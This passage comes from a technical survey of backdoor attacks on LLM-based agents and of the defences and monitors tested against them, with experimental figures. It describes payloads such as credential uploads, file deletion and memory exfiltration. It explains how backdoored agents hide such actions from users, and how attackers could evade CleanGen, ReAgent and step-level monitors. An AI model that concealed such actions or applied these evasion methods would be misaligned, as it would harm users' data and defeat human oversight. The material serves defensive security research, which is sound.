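An attacker who knows about these defences has an incentive to choose a payload that a clean model might have written. CleanGen handles varied payloads better than the methods that look for repetition, but it can miss plausible ones. Because a probability cannot exceed one, the ratio can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. Any token more likely than that will pass, however strongly the backdoor promotes it. When the answer is "Yes" or "No", or one of three well-known brands, the attacker's choice will often be above 5%.

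An attacker can also avoid detection by training the backdoor to produce its target output less consistently. Suppose a backdoored coding assistant gives an outdated encryption function a probability of 0.60, and the reference model gives it 0.04. The ratio is 15, which is below CleanGen's threshold, so CleanGen lets the function through. ConfGuard detects no run of near-certain tokens, and BAIT finds no fixed sentence because the surrounding program is different each time. The user still gets the outdated function in more than half of the affected programs.

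A lower threshold would catch this case. Reducing it from 20 to 5 raises the limit from 5% to 20%, and Li and colleagues found that CleanGen worked about as well at either setting. But the attacks they tested were not designed to stay below the threshold, and a lower one would replace more legitimate words when the suspect model has specialised knowledge that the reference model lacks.

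## How tool use changes the attack

In a chat model, the trigger is in the prompt and the payload is in the answer. With an agent, an attacker can also hide the trigger in a web page, a tool result or a stored note, and the payload can be a single tool call in a task that otherwise goes well.

*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to study these possibilities. In its example, a user asks for black sneakers in size 10 for less than $170. A normal agent searches Amazon, compares the results and chooses a Puma pair. The table shows how three kinds of backdoor change the task.

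| Type | Trigger | Search | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | None | All sneakers, on Amazon | Puma |
| Query attack | "Sneakers" in the request | Adidas sneakers only | Adidas |
| Observation attack | An Adidas pair in the search results | All sneakers, on Amazon | Adidas |
| Thought attack | The kind of task | All sneakers, on eBay | Puma |

At each step i, the agent produces a thought and action a_i and receives an observation o_i:

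a_i ∼ π(a_i | q, a_<i, o_<i),  o_i = O(a_i)

Here q is the user's request, π is the model's probability distribution, O is the environment (in this case the shop's website) and <i stands for all earlier steps. A query attack puts the trigger in q, so the agent can misbehave from the first step. An observation attack puts the trigger in one of the observations, so the first action is always normal. A thought attack changes only the intermediate steps, and the final answer is still correct.

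Yang and colleagues tested the first two attacks by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on data that included about 350 shopping examples. With five poisoned examples added, the query attack worked 37% of the time and the observation attack 17%. With 50, the success rates were 100% and 78%. A clean model already chose Adidas in 9% of the observation tests, so the observation attack's real effect is slightly smaller than its success rates suggest.

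The backdoored agents completed 94% and 89% of the sneaker tasks, compared with 86% for the clean model, so a defender who checked only task completion would not have noticed the attack. But the score for how well the purchases met the user's request fell from 65 to 48 in the query attack and from 64 to 40 in the observation attack.

Yang and colleagues tested the thought attack on translation tasks with three interchangeable tools, one of which the attacker wanted the agent to use. They counted the tasks in which the agent used only that tool and those in which it used the tool at least once, since a single call lets the tool's owner read the text. Poisoning raised both figures and left the task success rate about the same.

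Yang and colleagues also tried DAN, a detector designed for text classifiers, which looks for unusual activations. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean cases, it missed 83–96% of query attacks and every observation attack. Specifying which step to examine helped only with the query attacks. The researchers think the payload was hard to find because it was a short phrase in a long thought.

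### Who supplies the trigger

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between active and passive attacks. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into the agent's input. For example, someone with access to a company's server-management agent asks how many files a folder contains and adds a harmless-looking trigger phrase. The agent downloads and runs a malicious program, then counts the files and gives the right answer. In a passive attack, the attacker leaves the trigger for the agent to find, such as an invisible button on a web page or a product listing in a shop.

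The sneaker backdoor fits neither description, because an ordinary customer types the trigger without knowing what it does. A filter on user messages might catch an odd phrase that an attacker types, but there is nothing unusual to flag in the word "sneakers". The filter also doesn't check web pages, so it would miss a trigger that is a button on a page.

BadAgent's attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time on three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and the payload never appeared without the trigger. However, a large share of the training data, half, was poisoned. The success rates on operating-system tasks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests there were only about 20 test cases. Further fine-tuning on clean data barely helped, and the attacks still worked at least 90% of the time.

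Some later attacks need no planted text. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) uses the date in the system instructions as the trigger, so the backdoor becomes active once a chosen year arrives. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses place names, a range of network addresses, the language of the text and a formal style as triggers. Testing the model in a chat window could easily miss such triggers, because some of them depend on the system around the model.

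### Payloads that leave the task intact

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents whose trigger arrives in a tool's result. It distinguishes payloads that end the task from those that run alongside it. Deleting all the project's files ends the task, and the user notices at once. Installing a hidden program doesn't interfere with the task, so the agent can finish the work and report only that.

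In both cases the payload is a correctly formatted tool call, which the agent's software runs like any other. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time, but the success rate fell almost to zero unless the poisoned examples also taught the model to acknowledge the trigger in its reasoning. A defender who can read that reasoning might therefore find evidence of the attack even if the tool call looks routine.

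The agent's reply to the user is much less informative. The SilentCall backdoor, which uploads the user's credentials, fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. In 95% to 97% of cases, it made the upload call alongside the correct one, and in the main test no reply mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The backdoored model had learned not to mention the upload because the replies in its poisoned examples came unchanged from clean conversations.

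Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 models with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the training set. The shopping attack needed only 50, so a defender can't assume that a fixed number of poisoned examples is harmless. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the backdoor often activated on ordinary requests too, which would make it easier to find.

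### Sending out stored data

Many agents keep a memory of earlier conversations. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) shows how a backdoor can steal this memory using two ordinary tools. The trigger is a combination of words that the intended victims are likely to use. For people who stream video, it might be a question that names both a recording program and a streaming site.

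The agent calls its memory tool, which returns details such as the user's name and location. It then encodes them as a string of letters and numbers and puts the string in the web address of an apparent documentation search. The request goes to the attacker's server, which records the data and sends back useful information, so the user gets a helpful answer. Each call looks reasonable by itself. A defender would have to notice that the agent read private data and then sent a long, unreadable string to an outside address.

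Zhang and Pei planted the backdoor in three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and it succeeded at least 94% of the time. With triggers of two or more words, it activated on at most 0.3% of 5,000 general-purpose prompts. That is an easy test because few such prompts would concern streaming or the other chosen subjects. A harder test would use questions on those subjects that contain only some of the trigger words.

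Two commercial-style filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, let through more than 98% of the server's responses when these contained only relevant information. The filters were checking these responses, but the attack stole data through the agent's outgoing request. Zhang and Pei recommend, but did not test, limiting which sites an agent can contact, inspecting outgoing requests, and preventing a single task from both reading private memory and using the network.

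The attacker's server can also word its responses so that the agent draws more information out of the user. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns of conversation could reveal about 7.8 of 10 personal details if the user always cooperates. The estimate drops to about 2.6 if the attack has only a 50% chance of continuing at each turn.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists five conditions for such a theft. The agent must have access to a secret, the trigger must appear, the agent must have permission to act, there must be a route out, and someone must be able to receive the data. Removing any one condition prevents the leak. For example, an agent without network access can't send data to the attacker, even if its backdoor is intact.

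### Four attacks that share a name

All the backdoors so far in this section are in the model's weights. Researchers also use the word for attacks on other parts of an agent, and surveys group these attacks differently. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) puts backdoors and data poisoning in one category and injected instructions in another. Matsuoka groups attacks by where the malicious rule is stored, which is more useful to a defender because it determines what has to be cleaned.

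Matsuoka's definition extends the two-mode formula for a backdoored chat model:

p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal if T(x, e, m, h) = 1, and p_benign if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

Here a is the agent's output or action, x is the conversation, e is the environment (such as web pages and tool descriptions), m is stored memory and h is the state of the software that runs the agent. T equals 1 when the trigger is present. The rule can be stored in the model's weights, but a poisoned memory or a malicious tool can produce the same behaviour in a clean model.

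The table compares four places where an attacker can put the malicious instruction. The last column is inferred from how the chat-model defences work, because their developers did not design them for the other three cases.

| Location | How long it lasts | How to remove it | Defences that could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | As long as the model is in use | Replace or repair the model | Weight scans, attention checks, a reference model, retraining |
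| Memory or retrieval data | Until someone deletes the record | Rebuild the store from trusted records | Screening stored text, altering the prompt |
| A tool or plugin | As long as it is installed | Uninstall it and change any exposed passwords | Screening the tool's description and results |
| A one-off instruction in an email or web page | Usually one session | Clear the context | Input filters, altering the prompt |

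Scanning or retraining the model makes sense only if the backdoor is in its weights. Huang and colleagues removed about 56% of such backdoors in tool-calling agents by installing a second, known backdoor, and most of the rest by then making the model unlearn the known one. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the weights through web pages, if a developer trains a model on trajectories from an agent that visits them.

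CleanGen's comparison with a reference model could fail when the attack is in the agent's memory, because both models may follow the same poisoned record. The defender could withhold stored text from the reference model, but then their outputs might also differ when the agent uses memory legitimately.

To detect a one-off instruction in a web page, a defender could borrow the idea behind Trap on Text and change the user's request while keeping the page the same. If the agent still tries to send the same email, the instruction probably came from the page. This check is less useful against a malicious tool. If the tool's own code steals the data, the model may have behaved normally, and checking its attention or output would not reveal the theft.

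An attack can also move between locations. An agent might read a malicious instruction in an email and save it to memory, where it stays inactive until a later message triggers it. Deleting the email or replacing the model would not remove the instruction from memory.

### BackdoorAgent's results by stage

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, compared seven attacks on the same set of agents. They divide an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use. Their software alters one of these stages at a time, leaves the others unchanged and records the whole trajectory. The outputs of all three stages become part of the context for the next step:

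x_(t+1) = x_t ∪ {p_t, m_t, o_t}

where x_t is the context at step t, p_t is the plan, m_t is the retrieved memory and o_t is the tool's result. A trigger in any of them can therefore affect later steps.

The tests covered four applications, each with its own payload. A question-answering agent gave wrong answers, a coding agent deleted databases, a web agent bought the wrong items, and a driving agent did something unsafe, such as stopping suddenly. The table gives the average attack success rate for each stage.

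| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 77.97% | 60.28% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 54.82% | 23.07% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 75.39% | 48.98% |
| Qwen | 35.41% | 55.45% | 54.45% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 38.91% | 42.20% |

The attacks on closed models such as GPT and Claude altered the model's reasoning examples, the records it retrieved or the results of its tools, without changing its weights. These figures therefore measure how often a clean model acts on malicious context, and a scan of its weights would not detect the attack.

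Memory attacks were the most successful in every model family except DeepSeek, but their success rates depend heavily on how much of the memory is poisoned. The table's figures are for attacks that poisoned 20% of it. For the GPT models, the average success rate was 53% when a tenth of the memory was poisoned and 98% when half was. An attacker who can add only a few records to a large store might succeed much less often.

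The family averages are also less comparable than they look. The GPT average covers GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, while the Claude average covers only Sonnet 4.5. Both averages leave out the web agent, where the planning attack worked 97% of the time on Claude and never on GPT-4o-mini. Including it would raise Claude's planning average from 10% to 32%.

The planning figure for DeepSeek includes BadAgent, which Feng and colleagues ran only on open models. Without it, DeepSeek's average would be about 42%, close to that of the GPT models. BadAgent succeeded 7% to 27% of the time in these tests, compared with 85% or more in the original study. Feng and colleagues describe all their attacks as changes to one component of a running agent, so they may have skipped the model retraining used in the original attack.

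Attacks often succeeded at high rates while leaving task performance nearly normal. One memory attack on the GPT-4o-mini coding agent worked 98% of the time, while accuracy fell only from 59% to 57%. The question-answering figures are harder to interpret. In one case, the attack succeeded 96% of the time, yet 57% of the answers in the same runs were correct. These figures add up to more than 100%, so a successful attack can't always have meant a wrong answer.

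## Response-level checks applied to agents

CleanGen, which compares a suspect model's token probabilities with those of a reference model, stopped most of the attacks tested on chat models. Feng and colleagues used their *BackdoorAgent* software to check whether the same signal appears in agents. They recorded output token probabilities in clean and triggered runs and separated the tokens that served the attack from the rest. On average, the attack tokens had only slightly higher probabilities, and the gap varied between tasks, even when the attack succeeded.

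Feng and colleagues also tried to tell backdoored runs from clean ones by comparing the agent's model with a reference model. They pooled the results over tasks and attacks into an ROC curve, which plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. The curve was only modestly above the line for random guessing. They think the malicious tokens are obscured by ordinary reasoning, retrieved documents and tool results, and conclude that probability-based defences do not transfer directly to agents.

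That conclusion is too broad, because the attacks altered the agent's plans, memory or tool results, and a reference model that reads the same altered text may follow it too. Suppose a poisoned record led the agent to write a destructive database command with a probability of 0.90. If the reference model gave the command a probability of 0.75, the ratio would be 1.2, far below CleanGen's threshold of 20. If the malicious rule were instead in the weights of the agent's model, the reference model would be unlikely to write the command, and the ratio could be much higher.

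Dilution is also a weaker explanation than it seems, because CleanGen checks each token separately. Ten payload tokens, each with a ratio of 90, would all exceed the threshold however many ordinary tokens surrounded them. Feng and colleagues used CleanGen's signal without running the defence, so they did not measure ASR for an agent protected by it. Their test gives good reason to doubt that CleanGen works against poisoned memory and tools, but whether it works against poisoned weights remains an open question.

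### Chat-model defences on three agent tasks

In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025; not the CleanGen group) did put the backdoor in the weights. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on agent tasks and poisoned half of the training data to simulate an attacker who controls the training.

| Task | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|
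| Operating system | ".txt" | Delete text files |
| Database | "update" | Delete rows from the table being updated |
| Shopping | "sneaker" | Buy Adidas sneakers |

Each backdoor came in two versions. In the action-only version, the agent's thought stayed normal but its action was malicious. In the thought-action version, the agent also stated the malicious plan in its thought.

Existing defences did badly, especially on the database task. When the agent rephrased the user's instruction before acting on it, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 97% to 99%, because a rephrased request to update a table usually keeps the word "update". Pruning the 20% of parameters closest to zero left the ASR at 95% to 97% on the two open models. SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers to the same prompt, left it at 88% to 94% and wrongly flagged 7% to 32% of benign runs.

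The same defences look better on the operating-system task, where the thought-action backdoor had an ASR of 46% to 58% with rephrasing. But the main comparison includes no undefended agents, so part of that difference may come from a weaker attack there.

As a further defence, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored Llama 3 database agent on 3,000 clean samples for three passes, but the payload still occurred 93% of the time. The samples were general conversations, so this result is weak evidence about fine-tuning on clean database work. They also ranked the words in each prompt by how much they disturb its fluency, as ONION does. The meaningless trigger "cf" always ranked first, but the natural triggers ranked about 21st on average, so ONION would have to delete about 20 harmless words to remove one.

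### How ReAgent compares thoughts, actions and instructions

The defence that Li and colleagues propose, ReAgent, asks the agent's own model to look for inconsistencies. At each step i, an execution check asks whether the action A_i fits the thought T_i. Once the agent has finished, a planning check gives the model the whole series of thoughts and asks it to work out what the user must have requested:

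I′ = M(T₁, T₂, …, T_n)

Here M is the agent's model and I′ is the reconstructed instruction. The model then checks whether I′ matches the user's instruction, I. ReAgent flags the run if either check finds a mismatch.

For example, a user might ask the agent to find every occurrence of "error" in a text file, where the trigger ".txt" makes the agent delete files. If the agent's thought mentions only finding the file, the deletion doesn't match the thought, and the execution check should catch it. If the thought mentions the deletion, it matches the action, but the reconstructed instruction includes deleting files, which the user never requested, and the planning check should catch that.

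A backdoored agent can be caught by one check if its thoughts stay innocent while its action is malicious, and by the other if its thoughts match the action. When Li and colleagues ran the checks separately, each generally worked better against the type of backdoor it was meant for. Evidence from coding agents also suggests that it is hard to keep the thoughts innocent, since the Kerkoporta attack seldom worked unless the model's reasoning acknowledged the trigger.

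The wording of the checks strongly affects how well they work. ReAgent's prompts give examples of matching and mismatched cases for each kind of task and ask the model to explain its verdict. In one test, asking for an explanation reduced the false positive rate from 38% to 6% and the attack success rate from 14% to 10%. Standard measures of text similarity worked poorly in place of the model's judgement, because the two instructions being compared may differ by a single word, such as "Adidas".

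The table gives ReAgent's ASR, followed by its FPR.

| Task and version of the backdoor | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system, thought-action | 24% / 5% | 30% / 4% | 28% / 4% |
| Operating system, action-only | 44% / 5% | 47% / 6% | 24% / 3% |
| Database, thought-action | 4% / 8% | 6% / 7% | 10% / 6% |
| Database, action-only | 2% / 10% | 14% / 5% | 33% / 8% |
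| Shopping, thought-action | 12% / 17% | 16% / 24% | 37% / 16% |
| Shopping, action-only | 10% / 12% | 21% / 17% | 48% / 22% |

ReAgent had a lower attack success rate than the three rival defences in every row of the results table. It did best on the database task, where with GPT-3.5 it missed 4% of thought-action attacks and wrongly flagged 8% of benign runs. For action-only attacks, those rates were 2% and 10%. It did worst on action-only shopping attacks with Llama 3, where it missed 48% of attacks and wrongly flagged 22% of benign runs.

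These figures count an attack as stopped if ReAgent flags it, but a flag does not always prevent the harm. The planning check runs only after the task is over, so in the database task the agent may already have deleted the rows when the user is warned. To prevent the deletion, the defender would have to run the check before every irreversible action, using the agent's thoughts up to that point. Li and colleagues did not test this, and an unfinished series of thoughts would give the model less information for reconstructing the instruction.

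### Why a favoured brand is hard to catch

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent works poorly when the payload is one of several ways to do what the user asked. An agent asked to buy sneakers has to choose some brand. If a backdoored agent searches for Adidas, the reconstructed instruction might be "buy Adidas sneakers", which adds a detail but does not contradict the user. A clean agent that compares all the brands fairly and chooses Puma could produce "buy Puma sneakers", which differs from the request in the same way.

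A check strict enough to catch the backdoor would also flag many legitimate purchases. This may be why shopping had the highest false positive rates in the study, at 12% to 24%. Li and colleagues also found false alarms with simpler causes. For example, a model treated "below $40.00" and "within my price range" as different instructions.

CleanGen would have trouble with this payload even if the backdoor were in the weights. In one set of Yang and colleagues' sneaker tests, a clean model chose Adidas 9% of the time. At its usual threshold, CleanGen cannot reject a token to which the reference model assigns a 9% probability.

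The bias would be easier to see over many purchases. If a clean agent picked Adidas 9% of the time, three independent purchases would all be Adidas only about 0.07% of the time. ReAgent examines each task separately, so it cannot use this evidence. A defender who kept records of purchases could use it, but would have to suspect a brand bias and know how often a clean agent picks each brand.

### A compromised model as its own judge

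ReAgent uses the suspect model to do all the judging, so it needs no second model, retraining or numerical threshold. Li and colleagues assume that a backdoored model can still analyse text, since nobody would adopt an agent that had lost this ability. The low ASRs on the database task support this assumption for the backdoors Li and colleagues planted. Those backdoors changed what the agent did in a shell, a database or a shop, but the training did not teach the model to answer questions about consistency differently.

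An attacker who knew about ReAgent could train the model to pass its planning check. The check shows the model the user's instruction, so a trigger word in that instruction is also present during the check. The attacker could add training examples in which the model sees the trigger and answers that everything is consistent. If the examples used many different wordings, the attacker would not need ReAgent's exact prompts. SilentCall's replies never mentioned its uploads, which shows that models readily learn this kind of concealment.

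The attacker could also try to evade both checks. A thought such as "I should back up the settings before changing them" is consistent with an action that uploads a file, and the reconstructed instruction would contain only a sensible precaution. Li and colleagues report no test against an adaptive attacker, so the dilemma is plausible but still untested under those conditions.

ReAgent's design allows a separate judge, which would remove the risk that the same backdoor corrupts both the agent and the check, but this requires trusting another model. The judge's quality also matters. In an additional test on the operating-system task, ReAgent with GPT-4o, a stronger model, cut the ASR to 12% with an FPR of 6%. SelfCheckGPT also improved, to an ASR of 23% and an FPR of 7%, so ReAgent's lead over existing methods was smaller than with the weaker models.

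### False alarms over many steps

If a detector checks every step of a task, and each of the n steps has an independent chance f of a false alarm, the share of ordinary tasks with at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A detector with a false positive rate of 1% per step will raise at least one false alarm in 26% of clean 30-step tasks if errors are independent, which they rarely are within a task. If one unusual task set off most of the alarms, fewer tasks would be affected, but in the worst case the same rate could flag 30% of tasks. To keep false alarms to 1% of tasks with 30 independent steps, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.03% per step.

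Pallakonda and colleagues measured a per-call rate for a monitor that inspects SilentCall's tool calls before they run. A classifier with 66 million parameters labels each call safe, warning or critical. It was trained on 11,671 other tool calls, none of which contained the SilentCall payload. Critical calls go to a separate language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. The last column applies the formula to tasks with 30 calls.

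| Monitor | Payloads caught | FPR per call | Average delay per call | Ordinary 30-call tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms | 99.5% |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms | 41% |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms | 18% |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms | 20% |

The judge makes a large difference, but even the most accurate one would interrupt nearly a fifth of long tasks. The delay should be shorter in ordinary use, because almost a third of the calls in the test contained the payload and went to the judge, whereas the classifier sent on only about 16% of benign calls. At that rate, the average delay with Qwen3.5-2B would fall to about 200 ms.

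All the malicious calls contained the same upload command, so the 100% detection rates show only that the monitor keeps recognising one payload in different conversations, as Pallakonda and colleagues point out. The upload address also contained the letters "exfil", short for exfiltration, which may have made it easier to recognise. An upload to an address that resembled the company's own storage would be a harder test.

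#### Looking for the payload before deployment

The same team also tried to make the payload appear without the trigger, so that a defender could find it before using the agent. They raised the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely tokens more often, and gave the backdoored agents 1,000 ordinary requests. At a temperature of 2.0, the agents made the malicious call in 2% to 4% of runs. Models trained only on clean data never made it in 12,000 runs. At a rate of 2%, a defender would have a 98% chance of seeing the call at least once in 200 runs.

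The researchers recognised the upload command by searching for its exact text, which a real defender would not know. They suggest using their classifier instead, but have not tested that. If its false positive rate stayed at 16%, it would raise about 160 false alarms in 1,000 runs with one call each, compared with 20 to 40 real ones. Adding Qwen3.5-2B as a judge would reduce the false alarms to about 17, if the judge worked as well on the strange output that a high temperature produces.

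### Classifying whole trajectories

A detector can instead classify a trajectory as a whole. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 trajectories from agents built on six models, half of them backdoored. The detector reduces each trajectory to 51 numbers, including the time between steps, the variety of tools and the size of inputs and outputs. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classifies the trajectory from these numbers.

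Accuracy averaged 92.7% when the training and test trajectories came from the same model, but only 49.2%, no better than chance, when they came from different models. Time-based features varied most between models. Some of that variation may come from the providers' server hardware, which differed for each model.

Sanna's remedy was to train the classifier on trajectories from all six models and tell it which model had produced each one. This gave 90.6%, compared with 89.8% without the model labels, so nearly all the benefit came from having examples of every model. A company that adopts a new model would therefore need new benign and backdoored trajectories before it could rely on the detector. Sanna also estimates that, in a system with 9,900 ordinary sessions and 100 backdoored ones a day, the detector would catch 93 of the backdoored sessions but raise about 700 false alarms.

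The study simulated backdoors by placing malicious examples in the system instructions or by replacing the agent's tools. It excluded changes to the weights and did not test adaptive attackers. The accuracy it reported therefore shows that these attacks left traces in the agent's behaviour. A SilentCall-style backdoor, which adds one call to a normal task, might leave fewer.

#### Backdoors split among several agents

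Detecting some attacks seems to require a view of the whole run, because no single step contains the payload. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) rebuilt one such attack on a system in which a manager agent divides a task among three others. The model weights are clean, but four poisoned tool calls each return a normal result with a fragment of encrypted code at the end. The agents ignore the fragments but keep them in memory. After the run, a program outside the agents collects the fragments, decrypts them and executes the code.

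The detector reads the trajectory as it grows and computes statistics about the text, such as character entropy, which is high for encrypted data. It flagged 99.5% of the 428 successful attacks, typically with 12 steps left. A defender who controls what happens after the run could stop the attack before the fragments were combined. Almost no alarms came before the first fragment arrived, because there was nothing to detect until then.

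The detector wrongly flagged 1.1% of the runs that contained no fragments. This figure counts whole runs, so it already includes the effect of repeated checks. The detector flagged 27.6% of all the runs that the researchers labelled safe, but these include 553 runs in which fragments arrived and the code failed to assemble. The two rates imply that it flagged about 80% of those 553 runs. Most defenders would welcome these alarms, because someone had attacked the system, though unsuccessfully.

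Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested whether the detector needed the whole run by comparing it with one that sees only the current step. They also rewrote the logged fragments as ordinary English words, which hides the encryption. The table gives the share of successful attacks flagged when each detector had a false positive rate of about 1% on runs without fragments.

| What the detector uses | Encrypted fragments | Fragments rewritten as words |
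|---|---|---|
| Run so far, including text length | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| Run so far, without text length | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| Current step, including text length | 100% | 77.8% |
| Current step, without text length | 93.7% | 30.4% |

A single step was enough to detect attacks that used encrypted fragments. Earlier steps helped only when the fragments looked like words and the detector could not use their length, and even then the detector missed more than half of the attacks. A trajectory-level detector may therefore score highly even if seeing the whole trajectory helps it little.

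The detector also depended on the tools in its training data. After training on agents that called weather, news and geography services, it had an F1 score of zero on agents that searched a database. It still ranked attacked runs above safe ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.86, so the main problem was a badly placed threshold. A defender could probably set a better one using clean runs from the new system. AgentDoG, a guardrail model trained to recognise unsafe agent behaviour, did worse, flagging 92% of all runs, attacked or not, because the agents' reasoning looked normal in both.

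#### The limit on step-by-step checks

Two members of the same team worked out what happens when the fragments do not stand out at all. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove that any check that sees one fragment at a time must satisfy

TPR − FPR ≤ TV(benign, malicious)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. The proof is short for a check that makes no random choices, because such a check always flags the same set of texts. Its TPR is the probability that a malicious fragment falls in that set, and its FPR is the probability that a benign one does, so TPR minus FPR cannot exceed the TV distance. If the distance is 0.02, a check with an FPR of 1% can catch at most 3% of malicious fragments, however capable its model is.

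The limit also applies to ReAgent's execution check and to the SilentCall monitor if an attacker can make each step look ordinary. ReAgent's planning check covers more, but it uses only the agent's thoughts, which are benign in this kind of attack.

Hu and Wang tested a trained detector of malicious instructions on the AgentDojo benchmark. It recognised fragments of an attack that was simply cut into pieces with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84, but the AUC fell to about 0.50 when they made each fragment look like normal tool output. The detector did no better when the fragments were joined into one long text. A monitor that scored whether the fragments could fit together into a single object separated attacks from non-attacks perfectly.

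Hu and Wang then ran the attack on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It succeeded 58% to 100% of the time, and checks on individual steps made no difference. A filter that decoded the assembled fragments before they could run stopped every attack in 50 runs per model. But they had given the filter the family of encodings the attacker used, so they regard its result as an upper bound. How to find the right decoding for an unknown payload remains an unsolved problem.

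## Data screening, guardrails and weight monitors applied to agents

Few defences exist specifically for agents, as Xu and colleagues note in their survey, so a developer worried about backdoors will probably start with general-purpose tools. Boisvert and colleagues, whose backdoored agents leaked user data, tried three: guardrail models that screen training data, guardrail models that monitor the agent at work, and a monitor based on changes in the model's weights. None gave useful protection, though the test setup may partly explain the failure.

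### Three ways to poison an agent

Agents learn tasks from trajectories, also called traces. An attacker can contribute poisoned traces to the training data, or publish a base model that already has a backdoor and wait for developers to fine-tune it. Both methods also work against chat models, but environment poisoning exploits how developers train agents. Many developers have a strong teacher model work through tasks on websites or with tools, then train a smaller student model on its traces. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can corrupt the traces without access to the dataset.

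To do this, the attacker replaces an ordinary observation o with

o† = (o, t, j)

where t is the trigger and j is a set of instructions addressed to the teacher. If the teacher obeys, its trace pairs the trigger with a malicious action, and the student learns the pairing. An ordinary prompt injection (an instruction hidden in content that an agent reads) usually affects one session. Environment poisoning can affect every agent that later learns from the trace.

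Boisvert and colleagues tested all three methods on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline by calling tools. In one poisoned trace, a customer asks the agent to check an address, and the agent looks up a customer record that ends with the trigger, a privacy notice and a reference code. The agent then sends customer data to an outside server and carries on with its work. In WebArena, an agent completes tasks in a web browser. The trigger is a passage about website accessibility hidden in the page, and the payload is a call that sends the user's goal to the attacker.

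The attacks needed little poisoned data. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned traces in a set of about 4,000 had no effect on Qwen2.5 7B, 80 gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On WebArena, the backdoor first appeared at 225 poisoned examples, and 454 examples, or 1% of the data, gave an ASR of 99%.

Task success rates did little to reveal the poisoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on clean traces raised its success rate on τ-Bench from 23% to 42%, while fine-tuning on data with 5% poison raised it to 35%. A developer with only the poisoned data would see a large improvement. The gap of about six points between the two versions is more than twice the stated uncertainty of either figure, but a developer could notice it only by training both.

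To test environment poisoning on WebArena, the researchers followed a published method for collecting traces. Teacher agents browsed for dozens of steps, a second model described the goal the steps seemed to serve, and a third model discarded traces that made little sense. Still, 1,242 poisoned examples got past both models and made up 2.3% of the training data. When the student agents met the injected text again, they leaked data in 92% of WebArena tasks and 100% of τ-Bench tasks.

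That text contains instructions as well as a trigger, so some of these successes are ordinary prompt injection. Before fine-tuning, the same text worked 41% of the time on WebArena and 17% on τ-Bench. Environment poisoning therefore made the students much more likely to obey a particular injection. The researchers did not test whether it can plant a backdoor triggered by harmless text without instructions.

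### Screening the training data

Guardrail models are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe content, such as jailbreaks and harmful requests. Boisvert and colleagues ran the training data through four of them. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR), followed by the false positive rate (FPR).

| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning, WebArena | Direct poisoning, τ-Bench | Environment poisoning, WebArena | Environment poisoning, τ-Bench |
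|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

On directly poisoned data, no guardrail caught more than 8% of the malicious examples. The true positive rate never exceeded the false positive rate by more than 2.6 percentage points, so discarding examples at random would have worked about as well. A trigger written as a privacy notice or a passage about accessibility doesn't look like an attack. Attackers also have a good reason to choose such text, because at a poison rate of 5% on WebArena, a trigger of ordinary prose worked 98% of the time, compared with 8% for a string of random-looking codes of the same length.

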